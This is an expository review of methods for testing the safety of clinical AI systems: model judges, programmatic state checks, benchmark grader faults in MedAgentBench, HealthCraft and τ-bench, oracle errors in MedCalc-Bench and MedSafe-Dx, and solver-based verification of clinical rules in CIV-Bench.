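Defenders of model judges point out that clinicians also disagree with each other. In MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks, a panel of model judges agreed with clinicians slightly better (0.47) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.43). But a judge can match clinicians' level of agreement and still make different kinds of error. A judge with a threshold like GPT-5.4-nano's makes errors in one direction, and running it on more answers won't correct them.

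Defenders can also argue that many poor results come from poorly designed judges. The judge for surgical patients' questions had explicit categories, and the VERA-MH judge used the same detailed form as the clinicians. Narrow criteria seem to help, but builders still have to test them. When Pakull and colleagues added written rules for each criterion, all six models' ratings moved further from the experts'. Adding worked examples brought three of the six significantly closer.

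To learn whether a judge works, builders need enough clinicians' verdicts to compare with the judge's. Pauly, Herzog and colleagues (2026) built MedQADE, a German benchmark, partly for this purpose. Ten physicians all rated the answers to a core of 200 questions, which shows how much physicians differ, and two physicians rated each of another 3,600. A builder with less money could use the same design on a smaller scale.

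Giving the judge more evidence can also help. If an agent reports that it has booked a scan, a judge with the full trajectory can look for the step that placed the order, although a program could check the record for the order directly.

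## Unit tests and checks of what the system did

A program that inspects the record always gives the same verdict on the same record, and anyone can read its rules to see why. But someone has to define exactly what counts as safe, and the program will miss any harm the rules don't cover.

### Text, calculations and records

The simplest programs search the output for a pattern of characters. A program that checks for a dose of "5 mg" this way might also match "15 mg". Text patterns are better suited to fixed wording, such as the phone number of a crisis line.

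A unit test runs one piece of software on a chosen input and compares the result with the known correct output. For example, a tester can give a dose calculator a child's weight and check the number it returns. Unit tests work well for the calculators, lookups and filters that surround a language model, but they are less conclusive for the model itself, which may answer the same input differently next time.

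A state check inspects what an agent did. Suppose an agent is handling a patient who may have a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting, could make the bleeding fatal, so one criterion might be "no anticoagulant order exists for this patient". A program could check this in four steps:

1. Find all medication orders under this patient's identifier.
2. Discard any that someone has cancelled.
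3. Compare the remaining drugs with a list of anticoagulants.
4. Fail the agent if any of them match.

If the program's list of anticoagulants omits a newer drug, the program wrongly passes an agent that orders it. An agent that orders heparin and cancels it ten minutes later also passes, although a nurse may already have given the first dose. An agent that orders heparin for the wrong patient passes because the program looks at only one record. An agent that does nothing passes too, so the case also needs a check for actions the patient needs, such as an urgent scan.

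### MedAgentBench grades the request

Several recent studies of clinical agents build on MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (2026) uses it to test model judges on planted errors. The paper describes the benchmark as 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated record system with 100 de-identified patients. The system uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. An agent has up to eight rounds, and in each it can look something up, submit an order or other entry, or finish with an answer. The grader compares answers to lookup questions with reference answers and applies rules to the contents of submitted orders.

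The record system never saves those orders. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark only checks that an order is in a readable data format, then returns a success message to the agent. The benchmark's developers chose this design because restarting the server takes about 90 seconds. The grader can therefore check what the agent requested, but not whether a real system would have accepted it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses on the actual server, one created the referral and the other rejected it, but the benchmark would have reported success to the agent both times.

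This shortcut produced no false passes in their own experiments, because none of the 251 passing runs had sent an order to an address the server would refuse. But the failing agents never received an error message that might have helped them recover.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran each of 50 tasks five times to test whether agents were consistent. With more randomness in its output, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, it placed an order in only some runs. But the benchmark marked all five runs as failures for 22 tasks, so its score did not show that the agent had failed in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, older model, and these rates may be much lower for current models.

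The tasks and the grader also had problems. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that ended each task without doing anything passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in the benchmark's first two versions, because many of the patients needed no treatment. One part of the grader used the date of the test run to decide whether a follow-up scan was due, which made the expected action wrong for 4 of 30 patients when the test ran in 2025 or 2026. Other parts required formats that the instructions never mentioned, so correct orders failed.

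Mantravadi and colleagues corrected these faults and removed many of the tasks where no action was needed. A system that does nothing passes only 8.9% of the resulting 508 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27.6%, but Claude's score shows little about its clinical decisions because the testing software rejected most of its responses for their format. All six models tested scored zero on tasks about a patient's average heart rate, which might be due to a fault that the corrections missed.

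Only three of the benchmark's original 300 tasks require a medication order, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent prescribes safely.

### Missing and duplicate orders

A benchmark that saves orders can check the record afterwards, as *PhysicianBench* (2026) does. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does the same in its benchmark, MedToolFault, which adds software failures to MedAgentBench's tasks. An agent succeeds in MedToolFault only if its answer is correct and the record contains every required change and no forbidden ones.

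One of the failures is a timeout, after which the agent can't tell whether its order went through. If it did, sending it again creates a duplicate, and the patient may get a double dose. If it didn't, moving on leaves the patient without treatment. Zhan and colleagues tested both situations with the same error message. When the order had gone through, a version of Qwen3-8B with a policy of routinely retrying created duplicates in 51 of 60 attempts, compared with 5 of 60 without it. A program that checks only the contents of each order would find nothing wrong, because both copies are correct.

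Zhan and colleagues count omissions separately from forbidden changes. On one set of tasks, they gave Qwen3.5-9B a safeguard that verifies information and orders. Cases with a forbidden change fell from 12 to 0 out of 435, which a benchmark that counted only forbidden changes would have scored as a gain in safety. But successful runs also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. The safeguard had replaced detailed error messages with a generic one. The agent then kept repeating invalid requests and left required orders unplaced.

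### HealthCraft

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) combines state checks with a model judge. It simulates an emergency department with 3,987 linked records of patients, beds, staff, medicines and so on, and gives agents 24 tools for reading and changing them. Dent, a physician at a small company called GOATnote, is the paper's only author and released HealthCraft in May 2026.

The benchmark has 195 tasks and 2,255 criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical. Programs check some criteria against a log of the agent's actions and check others by searching the agent's final message for text patterns. A model judge scores the remaining 63.5%. Dent prefers to check the log where possible, partly because searching for text patterns alone had a 75% false-positive rate in an earlier project.

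The score for a run, called the reward, has a gate:

reward = 0 if the agent fails any safety-critical criterion

reward = criteria met / all criteria otherwise

To pass a task, an agent must meet every criterion. Dent ran each task three times with two models:

| Result, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs | 13.8% | 3.1% |
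| Runs with a safety-critical failure | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |

On tasks with long sequences of steps, Claude passed 1.0% of runs and GPT-5.4 passed none.

Some of the safety-critical criteria require the agent to verify insurance approval or acknowledge the US law on emergency treatment, so failing one isn't always dangerous, and the 34.0% can't be read as the share of runs that would injure someone. The simulation also leaves out harm from delayed treatment, a major source of harm in emergency care, because patients' conditions don't change while the agent works. For example, a patient with an infection doesn't get worse if the agent takes too long to treat it.

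To prevent models from grading themselves, Dent had GPT-5.4 judge Claude's runs and Claude judge GPT-5.4's. If one judge is stricter than the other, part of the difference between the two models' scores comes from the judges. Having both judges score both models would separate differences in strictness from differences in performance.

Most of the 195 tasks call for action, so Dent later added ten where the agent should hold back. In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the agents met 96.2% of the criteria that prohibited something, but the few failures were serious. One patient had alcoholic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, with normal blood sugar. The agents started insulin in 4 of 6 runs, which could have made the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. Another patient had stroke-like symptoms caused by low blood sugar, and in 2 of 6 runs the agents ordered a clot-dissolving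 drug before treating the low blood sugar.

### Checking the judge against the log

Many of the criteria that Dent gave to the model judge concern whether the agent took a particular action, which a program can often determine from the log. He rewrote 44 of these criteria as state checks and applied them to the saved runs, which produced 264 verdicts. These matched the judge's verdicts in 76.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.402.

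Dent attributes 46 of the 63 disagreements to hallucination by the judge, which had passed the agent for an action when the log contained no matching successful action. Five of these 46 cases involved safety-critical criteria. Passing an agent for an order it never placed is a false-safe error, the kind a safety benchmark most needs to avoid.

The figure of 46 may be too high. The rules that assigned the labels checked for hallucination before checking whether the agent had used a different name for a drug or had tried and failed to place the order, so some of the 46 may have had one of these explanations. Dent is waiting for physicians to review the disagreements before he uses the new checks for 26 of the 44 criteria. For 10 other criteria, the program and the judge agreed on every run.

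Dent also reports a kappa of 0.553 for the judge but describes it inconsistently. The main text says it comes from dual grading on 100 trajectories, which suggests a comparison between two graders. An appendix describes a test-retest sample in which the judge graded each of 100 criteria three times, which would only measure the judge's consistency with itself.

### Attempted and completed orders

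A state check has to distinguish between trying to place an order and succeeding, as one fault in the simulator shows. The simulator could not process orders for blood products, so it returned an error even when an agent had ordered blood correctly. A check for completed orders would have marked these agents as failing because of a fault in the benchmark.

Dent therefore gave agents credit for attempting the order. The first version of his program accepted any error as evidence of an attempt, so it gave GPT-5.4 credit for a run in which the model repeatedly left out a required field and never produced a valid order. The final version counts a failed order as an attempt only when the simulator caused the error.

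A builder should usually count attempts at forbidden actions as well as completed ones. If an agent tries to order an anticoagulant for the patient with the torn aorta and the simulator crashes, no order exists and the original state check passes, even though the order would have gone through in a hospital with working software.

### Six faults that changed the scores

The blood-product fault was still present when Dent produced the published results. Before that, he had fixed six others:

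- The grader ignored parts of some conditions.
- The tool descriptions that agents saw did not match what the server accepted.
- Some patient records lacked links that the criteria relied on.
- Some prompts repeated the policy text, which pushed out clinical information.
- If the medical knowledge base was unavailable, the software silently switched to a version with only five conditions.
- The transfer tool marked a patient's transfer as complete before logging the receiving hospital's response.

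After the fixes, Claude's average reward fell from 0.730 to 0.634, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.264 to 0.546. Claude's lead shrank from 0.466 to 0.088. Dent's explanation is that GPT-5.4 followed the faulty tool descriptions literally, whereas Claude adapted when it got an error message. Claude's earlier score may have been too high because the old grader was too lenient. When Dent rescored the earlier runs with the corrected grader, 611 verdicts changed, 602 of them from met to unmet.

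He made all the fixes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Anyone using the earlier results to choose between the two models would have seen a large difference that mostly disappeared once the benchmark worked properly.

### What random tests miss

Builders can look for such faults by running the software on many random inputs, but these tests can miss a rare fault, just as a set of cases can miss a rare harm. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a thousand independent tests will miss it 37% of the time. If it affects one in 10,000, they will miss it 90% of the time, and by the rule of three, a 95% chance of finding it would take about 30,000 tests. Builders can run a dose calculator that many times at little expense, but not an agent. Each test also needs a known correct answer.

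Boundary tests are more efficient because they concentrate on the values where a program's behaviour should change. In one MedAgentBench task that Mantravadi and colleagues examined, the agent should order 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 that the patient's level falls below 3.5. A tester would try 3.4, which should produce an order for 10 units, and 3.5, which should produce none. The benchmark's magnesium rule uses only results from the past 24 hours, so a tester would also try results slightly less and slightly more than 24 hours old.

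Testers can apply the same idea to a language model, which has no written threshold to inspect. They can give it otherwise identical patients with potassium levels from 3.3 to 3.7 and see where it starts to recommend treatment. These tests won't find a fault far from any known boundary, such as one that occurs only with an unusual combination of drugs.

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. The tester plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and counts how many the tests catch. Suppose someone has tested the potassium rule only at 2.8, which is clearly low, and 4.2, which is clearly normal:

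| Planted fault | Tests at 2.8 and 4.2 | Test at 3.4 | Test at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places an order at 3.5 or below | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Places an order only below 3.4 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Orders a tenth of the correct dose | Caught | Caught | Missed |

The correct program passes both original tests, but those tests catch only one of the three planted faults. Adding the two boundary tests catches all three. This result depends on which faults the tester thinks to plant, so catching them all does not show that the program has no others.

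### Testing the grader

A benchmark's grader is also a program, so builders can plant faults in it the same way. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, did this with τ-bench, a non-clinical benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers.

τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by carrying out a reference solution in the same database that the agent used. It did not undo these changes afterwards. The first score was unaffected, because the grader had already recorded the agent's result. But Chen's own software scored each run again after the session had ended, and by then the database contained the reference solution. Even an agent that had only said goodbye could pass the database check.

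Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions in a clean database to correct the scores of 4,320 runs. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest corrected score, but its lead over the next model was within the margin of error.

To catch such problems, Chen wrote eight checks. Three use control runs whose correct verdict is known: a run that accomplishes nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and a correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling must pass. The other five check that scoring doesn't alter a run's data and that the verdict stays the same if the grader scores the run twice or scores runs in a different order.

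Chen then planted seven kinds of defect, including a grader that passes everything, one that ignores the database, and one whose verdict depends on the order of the runs. Testing several variants of each defect in three settings gave 63 combinations, of which 57 measurably changed the grader's behaviour. The checks caught 54 of those 57. All three misses involved the same variant, a grader that hides its own errors. Chen designed both the defects and the checks, so the detection rate for unknown faults could be lower.

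The checks also missed an existing fault in τ-bench. Its grader accepts a required number even when it appears inside a longer one, so a clinical benchmark with the same fault would accept 50 mg where the correct dose is 5 mg. A builder could catch this by adding a control run with a nearly correct answer that the grader must reject.

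## Independent oracles: where the correct answer comes from

A grader needs the correct dose, 5 mg, to reject an answer of 50 mg. Software testers call the source of the correct answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. An oracle can be wrong. If a dosing table contains a misprint, a program that grades against it will fail systems that give the right dose and pass systems that repeat the misprint.

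### Authority and mechanism

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models wrote software oracles or acted as them. It sorts the oracles by source of authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend a verdict rather than the mechanism that computes it. The table shows how many studies relied mainly on each source and gives a clinical equivalent for each.

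| Source of authority | Studies | Clinical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | 35 | The maximum dose on a drug label |
| The current program or its tests | 17 | Whatever the hospital's dose calculator returns today |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | A model judge with no reference material |
| A person's criteria | 7 | A clinician's rubric or a panel's consensus |
| A separate program | 5 | Another company's dose calculator |
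| An earlier version | 2 | Last year's release of the same calculator |
| An obvious failure | 0 | A crash or a negative dose |

The term "model judge" describes how an answer is graded, but does not identify the source of the correct answer. A judge that rejects a dose of paracetamol may be relying on the drug label in its prompt, on a physician's criterion, or on what it learned in training. The verdict may read the same in each case, but if a developer disputes it, people can check it only against the label or the criterion. Likewise, if a programmatic state check uses a list of anticoagulants written by a language model, its verdict still depends on that model's knowledge.

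Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle's source limits how far anyone should trust its verdict. Their argument is conceptual rather than empirical, and they accept that a faulty specification can be worse than a well-tested second program. All but three of the studies assessed how well their oracles work. Of these, 52 compared the oracle with one already accepted as correct, and only 13 planted faults to see whether the oracle caught them.

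### What clinical oracles can decide

| Oracle | Can decide | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Dose or risk calculator | The number that follows from given inputs | Whether the inputs are right or the calculator suits the patient |
| Drug-interaction reference | Whether its editors list two drugs as interacting | Whether this patient should take both |
| Published guideline | What its authors recommend for a described group | What to do for patients it doesn't describe |
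| Simulator's hidden diagnosis | Which condition the simulator gave the patient | How real patients with that condition present |
| Laboratory or pathology result | Whether a sample showed the disease | Whether the clinician should have suspected it beforehand |
| Later outcome | What happened to the patient | Whether the advice caused it |

Drug-interaction references work well for detecting when an answer omits a known risk. They are less useful for deciding whether a prescription was wrong, because doctors sometimes combine interacting drugs on purpose. For example, many patients take two anti-clotting drugs after receiving a stent, although the combination makes bleeding more likely. A missing entry is also weak evidence that two drugs are safe together, since it may only mean that nobody has studied the pair.

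A biopsy or blood culture gives evidence from the patient's body instead of from medical texts, so its errors are unlikely to match those of a language model. But only patients whose doctors ordered the test have a result. A benchmark built from biopsies therefore leaves out the people whose cancer nobody suspected, who may also be the ones an AI is most likely to miss.

Patient outcomes are the most direct measure of safety, but luck and treatment both affect them. A man with a heart attack may survive even though a chatbot told him to rest at home. If an AI warns of sepsis and the doctors give antibiotics in time, the patient's recovery can make the warning look like a false alarm.

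### MedCalc-Bench and its wrong answers

Medical calculators seem to be the safest oracles because their formulas are public and arithmetic leaves little room for opinion. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses 55 of them in a benchmark of 1,047 cases. Each case has a patient note and a question about a value such as the patient's kidney function or risk score. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the input values, medical professionals checked and corrected them, and scripts computed the answers.

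*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) concluded that at least 27% of these answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, the script counted part of a coma score twice. A third case required a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

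To find errors in the benchmark's original answers, Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each one five times, using web search and code but without seeing the original. They generally kept a new answer if at least four runs agreed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases, one physician per case. Their answers matched the new ones in 37 cases and the original ones in 10. The original answers are more accurate than this across the whole benchmark, where most cases were less disputed.

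*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the calculators' code. One was a misspelling of "liver disease", so patients with liver disease got no points for it in a score of their other illnesses. A clinician who verified the extracted values would not have noticed the error, because the values were right.

The benchmark also has a construct validity problem. When Krohn-Grimberghe put the calculator's formula and rules in the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Much of the original score therefore reflected whether the model remembered formulas, which clinicians normally look up.

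### Guidelines that conflict or change

Some disputed answers in MedCalc-Bench were correct under one set of rules but not another. Doctors convert opioid doses into equivalent morphine doses to judge overdose risk. Ye and colleagues note that older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guideline multiplies by 4.7. For a patient taking 70 mg of methadone a day, the equivalent is 840 mg of morphine under the old rule and 329 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish the old rule.

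Guidelines can conflict even when they are all up to date. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, examined 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. A language model turned the recommendations into logical rules, an expert corrected them, and a solver searched for patients to whom two rules gave incompatible advice. Only 37 pairs of rules conflicted for exactly the same group of patients. Another 2,442 pairs conflicted only for patients who met the conditions of both rules, such as people with kidney disease and low blood pressure. A benchmark whose patients each have one disease would contain few of these conflicts, though many real patients have several diseases.

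Turning a guideline into an oracle adds errors. An expert checked 565 rules and found that about a fifth needed correction. The most common error was lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" could become a rule for everyone, including people without type 2 diabetes.

When guidelines conflict, builders can state the country or accept either recommendation, much as they do when clinicians disagree. Each case should also name the edition of the guideline it relies on.

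### MedSafe-Dx and the simulator's hidden diagnosis

A simulator seems to avoid the oracle problem because it sets the patient's disease before generating the symptoms. MedSafe-Dx takes its 900 patients from DDXPlus, a public set of simulated patients. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes how doctors used published papers and their own experience to specify the typical and atypical symptoms of each disease. The model under test receives a summary of the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history. It lists up to five diagnoses and may flag one as concerning, which counts as escalating care beyond a routine visit.

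The hidden diagnosis is known exactly, but it depends on how the simulator generates patients. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) reports that the true diagnosis is always one of 49 conditions, which do not include sepsis. Simulated patients never have two new illnesses at once. Converting the cases to text also loses information, so jaundice appears as a "yellow skin lesion". This may have contributed to GPT-6 Astra missing 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers, although Claude Opus 5.5 missed none.

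A patient's final diagnosis doesn't determine what a doctor should do before the diagnosis is known. The first version of the benchmark used the single severity that DDXPlus gives each condition. It therefore labelled an anaemic patient with black stools who was taking a blood thinner as benign, although black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. An audit compared the labels for 150 cases with a reference based on medical literature. The reference provided an answer for 142 cases, and the old labels were wrong for 37 of them. Using a single severity for each condition caused 25 of these errors.

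Version 0.3 applies rules that are based on each patient's symptoms and cite a published source. Cortico fixed the rules in advance and tested them on 250 new cases. The rules failed three of the criteria, mostly because of one group of patients, so Cortico excluded that group and tested them on 250 more cases. This time the rules matched the reference in 196 of 203 decided cases (96.6%). However, the exclusions make the benchmark easier. In the audit, 27.0% of models' answers on excluded cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on the remaining cases.

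Scoring is pure arithmetic. Missing a serious patient costs 7 points, escalating a serious patient for the wrong reason costs 1, and escalating a benign patient costs 1. Serious and benign patients have equal weight. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of serious patients, gave the wrong reason for 5.3%, and escalated 27.7% of benign ones:

average cost = ½ × (7 × 0.019 + 0.053) + ½ × 0.277 ≈ 0.23

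Flagging a possible heart attack in every patient would cost 0.87, and the benchmark sets this policy at zero:

score = 100 × (1 − 0.23 / 0.87) ≈ 73.5 (using unrounded costs)

This was the highest score of the 20 models, but not clearly higher than the next four. In *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem*, Cortico's chief executive, Van Oyen (2026), expects models to do worse with real patients, whose symptoms are messier. The benchmark can't test that prediction because all its patients come from the simulator.

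### How shared errors hide

An oracle that is sometimes wrong can still catch most of a system's errors if the two tend to be wrong about different cases. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 5% of them are unsafe. The oracle also gives the wrong verdict on 5% of the answers. Each makes 500 errors, but the result depends on how many of these fall on the same answers:

| Oracle is wrong on | Unsafe answers hidden | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers failed | Reported unsafe rate |
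|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the unsafe answers (independent) | 25 | 475 | 475 | 9.5% |
| Half of the unsafe answers | 250 | 250 | 250 | 5.0% |
| All of the unsafe answers | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The more errors the system and the oracle share, the safer the system looks. If the oracle's errors are independent of the system's, 5% of the system's errors stay hidden. The reported error rate is almost twice the true one, but anyone who reviews the failed answers will find most of the real problems among them. If the oracle is wrong on half of the unsafe answers, half of the system's errors stay hidden, even though the reported rate happens to equal the true one.

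For numerical answers, an error stays hidden only if the system and the oracle produce nearly the same wrong number. Independent mistakes rarely match this closely, but two programs that use the same faulty formula will produce the same wrong number every time.

When a rule and its test share an error, it is often because one person wrote both. If she believes a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't, the rule will allow the drug and the test will pass. Two people who work separately can also make the same mistake if they read the same ambiguous sentence in a guideline.

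A benchmark may also score language models that helped build it. Cortico checked its rules against a reference from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped draft the rules. These strong models might rank highly anyway, but they may also benefit from rules that reflect their own judgement. Cortico marks their scores for this reason, and clinicians are still reviewing the ratings.

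This kind of circular scoring can be harder to spot when the test cases come from the system's own output. Xie and Du report that their method for finding conflicts between guidelines scored 0.861 out of 1, while GPT-5 scored 0.298. Experts checked the test cases, but the cases came from the method's own results, so the test was unlikely to include conflicts the method had missed. This probably favoured the method.

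### Checking for independence

Builders can reduce shared errors by having one team write the rule and another write the oracle, without seeing each other's work. Using different sources, such as a guideline and the drug's label, also helps. A second oracle can reduce shared errors too, but only if it works differently from the first. The five Gemini runs that recomputed the MedCalc-Bench answers could correct random errors in individual runs, but all five could misinterpret a scoring rule in the same way. An earlier audit by the same model had flagged 26.6% of the original answers, close to the later 27%. Ye and colleagues treat the match as a consistency check, though agreement from a different model would have been more convincing.

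Running concrete cases can expose errors that are easy to overlook in code. A tester could calculate an invented patient's illness score by hand, run the calculator, then add liver disease and run it again. The misspelling in MedCalc-Bench would have left the score unchanged, revealing the error.

Auditing cases where the system and the oracle disagree is an efficient use of clinicians' time. Unless a case has more than one acceptable answer, at least one of the two must be wrong. In MedSafe-Dx, patients with localised swelling would be a good place to start. The rules classify 18 of them as benign, but every model except the two from Meta escalated at least 15 of those 18. These models may be too cautious, or the benign label may be wrong.

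Reviewing only the cases where the system and the oracle disagree misses the errors they share. Clinicians therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, and the sample has to be large enough to rule out a high error rate. Cortico spot-checked 10 cases on which its two AI reviewers agreed. Even if all 10 were right, the error rate among such cases could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

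A builder can measure the overlap directly by using a third source to identify the system's errors and then counting how many the oracle passed. In Cortico's audit of its old labels, 325 answers were unsafe according to the reference, and the benchmark had passed or not scored 140 of them (43%). The accuracy of that estimate depends on the reference, which AI models helped to write. For a rule with few possible inputs, a program can compare the rule with a second version on every input, which avoids sampling.

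## Formal verification of clinical rules

Testing a rule on every possible input works only when there are few inputs. A rule that depends on 50 yes-or-no facts has about a quadrillion possible inputs, too many for a program to try. Formal verification can often check such a rule anyway, because a solver analyzes the rule's logic and can rule out violations for enormous groups of inputs in one step. If it succeeds, it proves that a stated property, called the specification, holds for every possible input.

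A proof requires exact definitions of both the system and the property being proved. Nobody has an exact definition of safe advice, and exact verification methods for neural networks can't handle the largest language models. But many clinical systems put explicit rules around the model. When an agent proposes a drug order, for example, a short program might check it against the patient's allergies and block it if there is a conflict. A solver can prove properties of that program. The proof doesn't cover how the allergy list reached the program or what the model tells the patient afterwards.

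### A stroke rule, step by step

Alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, can restore blood flow after a stroke caused by a clot, but it can also cause fatal bleeding. In *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, Basu and colleagues (2026) verified a rule from the 2019 American stroke guideline against giving alteplase if the patient's blood pressure is at or above 185/110 or there is bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage).

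In a simplified version, the rule layer receives four facts: the systolic pressure S (the first number), the diastolic pressure D (the second), whether a scan shows a haemorrhage (H), and whether the patient otherwise qualifies for the drug (Q). The program's rule is:

recommend = Q and not (S ≥ 185 or D ≥ 110 or H)

The specification is that no patient with a contraindication gets a recommendation:

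if (S ≥ 185 or D ≥ 110 or H), then not recommend

A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a statement true. The verifier therefore gives it the negation of the specification, which describes a patient who should not get the drug but does:

(S ≥ 185 or D ≥ 110 or H) and recommend

The solver can then reason as follows:

1. For "recommend" to be true, Q must be true, S must be below 185, D must be below 110, and H must be false.
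2. The part in brackets needs at least one of S ≥ 185, D ≥ 110 or H.
3. Each of these contradicts something in step 1.
4. No possibilities remain, so no such patient exists.

The solver reports that the statement is unsatisfiable, which proves the specification for every combination of the four facts.

Suppose a programmer forgets the diastolic limit and writes "Q and not (S ≥ 185 or H)". Step 1 no longer restricts D, so the solver can make the statement true and returns a counterexample, such as a patient with a blood pressure of 150/115 and no haemorrhage. Anyone can confirm the fault by running the program on that patient.

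The third possible result is "unknown", which usually means the solver ran out of time. A verifier must report this as an abstention, because a counterexample may still exist.

### Obligations that last across visits

Some safety requirements apply to a whole course of care. For example, if a patient tells her clinic that she can't afford food, the software should keep that need open until someone resolves it. A solver can check this requirement by bounded model checking. The verifier describes the software's state and how each event changes it. Here the state is whether the need is open and how many visits have passed since anyone updated it. The verifier makes one copy of these variables for each visit, links each copy to the next, and has the solver search for a sequence of events in which the need closes although nobody resolved it.

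If the software automatically closes any item after four visits without an update, a check limited to three visits would find nothing wrong, while a check of six would return the faulty sequence. A clean result therefore applies only up to the chosen number of visits.

K-induction can sometimes remove this limit. The solver first proves that the property holds for the first k visits. It then proves that whenever the property has held for k visits in a row, it also holds at the next one. Together, these prove the property for any number of visits. The second proof can fail even if the software is safe, and the builder then has only the bounded result.

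### CIV-Bench

Basu and colleagues released CIV-Bench in June 2026 to compare a solver with other ways of checking clinical rules. They all work for Waymark, a company that provides free medical and social services to Medicaid patients. Each case is a set of invented rules and a property, and the scorer has to decide whether the rules can ever violate the property. The rules can violate it in 612 of the 832 cases.

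The cases cover eight areas of care. Some concern a single visit. For example, a missing vital sign must not make a patient seem less urgent, and no later rule may re-enable a drug that a safety rule has disabled. Others require that an unmet social need, a treatment preference or a patient's treatment for opioid addiction carry over from one visit to the next. A separate group of stress cases is designed to be hard to compute, for instance by placing one faulty rule among many irrelevant ones.

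A program established the correct answers by trying every input to the single-visit rules and exploring every state the multi-visit rules could reach. For each violation, it stored an example and ran the rules on it to confirm the fault. The program did not use a solver, so the answers did not depend on the method under test.

Basu and colleagues then tested the solver Z3, two model judges, and random testing with 1,000 inputs or event sequences per case. The judges were given the rules with neutral names, so that a label such as "faulty rule" could not reveal the answer.

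| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | False-safe verdicts | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (Z3) | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 6 | 30.2 |
| Random testing | 569 | 0 | 43 | 0.004 |

Qwen3-8B gave 17 wrong verdicts, all on the stress cases. It missed ten violations but called only six of them safe, presumably because it gave no usable verdict on the other four. On the realistic cases, this small model did as well as GPT-5.5.

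Random testing missed 27 realistic violations, all of which required a particular sequence of visits, and 16 stress violations. Its performance depended on what the benchmark calls depth, which for most cases is the number of conditions that must coincide or the number of visits that a violation takes:

| Depth | Solver and GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-8B | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |
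| 6 | 100% | 95.2% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| 12 | 100% | 78.6% | 35.7% |

The deeper groups are small, and the recovery at depth 8 reflects a different mix of cases.

Three physicians also examined 30 of the cases independently and without tools. By majority vote they found 16 of 20 violations and raised one false alarm in the other ten cases. They found every violation up to depth 3, three of four at depth 4, and one of four at depth 6. Their kappa was only 0.22, so they often disagreed about individual cases. On the same 30 cases, the solver and the judge found all 20 violations and random testing found 18.

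The result suggests that a clinician's approval of a long list of interacting rules is weak evidence that the rules are safe in combination. It has little bearing on how well physicians judge advice about a patient, because physicians don't usually read rules for hidden interactions.

### Three published guidelines

Because the benchmark's rules are invented, Basu and colleagues also encoded parts of three real guidelines. The solver proved that each correct encoding met its specification. When the researchers planted a plausible transcription mistake in each encoding, the solver returned a patient whom the mistake would affect.

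| Guideline | Planted mistake | Patient the solver found |
|---|---|---|
| Fever in infants aged 8 to 60 days | Omits the neutrophil count, a sign of possible infection | A 22-day-old with a high count goes home |
| Severe high blood pressure in pregnancy | Requires both pressures to be high, instead of either | A patient with one very high reading gets no urgent treatment |
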